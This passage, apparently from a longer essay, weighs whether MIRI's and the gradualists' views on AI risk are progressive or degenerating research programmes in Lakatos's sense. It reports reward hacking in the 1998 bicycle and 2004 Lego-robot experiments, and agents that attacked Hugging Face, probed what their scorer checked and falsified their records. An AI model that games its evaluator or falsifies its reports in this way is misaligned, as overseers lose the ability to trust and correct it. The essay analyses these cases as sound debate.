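One critic proposed a test in which, by 2029, somebody builds a robot that cleans a room to its owner's satisfaction, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral rules and lets people switch it off. He thought this would show that a substantial part of the alignment problem had been solved, and expected many people on LessWrong to deny it. Yudkowsky could reply that such a robot is too weak to be dangerous. If he said so now, the robot's arrival wouldn't count against his view, but he also couldn't cite a robot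 that did break vases as evidence for it.

### Lakatos and the excuses on both sides

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result. They protect its central claims by changing the assumptions around them. He called a research programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain results already known.

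MIRI's central claims are that a sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend and that its makers will get one try at getting it right. The assumptions around these claims have changed a great deal. The AI in MIRI's older stories was a carefully designed program with a formula for a goal, while in the newer ones it is a huge network that nobody understands. To be progressive in Lakatos's sense, the new version of the theory would have to predict something surprising.

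Reward hacking is the usual candidate, but researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, the designers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, the designers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to keep driving forwards and backwards along a straight section.

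A better candidate is Yudkowsky's remark in 2021 that systems would learn what their operators notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to work out what their scorer checked, and falsified their records accordingly. But he gave no date or probability, and the agents were mostly deceiving a scorer rather than their operators, so the remark was only partly a successful prediction. Barnett and colleagues are right that MIRI's programme has explained more about the path to powerful AI after the fact than it has predicted, though it could still be right about where that path leads.

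Gradualists have also protected their central claims from falsification. Under Christiano's rule, a jump counts as evidence against his view only if the field was valuable and crowded at the time. The table lists some results that fit each view poorly and how its defenders have explained them.

| Result | View it troubles | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advanced quickly without improving itself | Sharp threshold | Self-improvement matters later |
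| Chatbots understand what people mean | Sharp threshold | The hard part is making an AI care |
| Go programs jumped ahead of their trend | Gradualist | A large laboratory replaced lone programmers |
| AlphaFold 2 far surpassed its rivals | Gradualist | It had little economic value |
| AI won Olympiad gold earlier than Christiano expected | Gradualist | Few people had invested in theorem-proving |

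Each explanation may be correct. Christiano had said before the Olympiad result that his claims were about crowded fields, so he didn't invent the condition to escape it. But he also said in 2021 that language modelling, from which today's largest AI businesses grew, was not very competitive. Defenders of a theory that applies only to a more crowded future could have explained away nearly every surprise of the past decade, just as defenders of a theory about the first critical try can explain away nearly every year of good behaviour by AI systems.

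The gradualists' excuse, that too few people had been working on a problem, is getting weaker, because companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and the leading laboratories compete on almost the same products. If one of them now made a sudden leap like DeepMind's in Go, in an ability that its rivals were also trying to build, Christiano could hardly use that excuse. MIRI can keep using its own excuse, that today's systems are still too weak for us to learn much from them, indefinitely unless it says how capable a system would have to be before its good behaviour counted as evidence.
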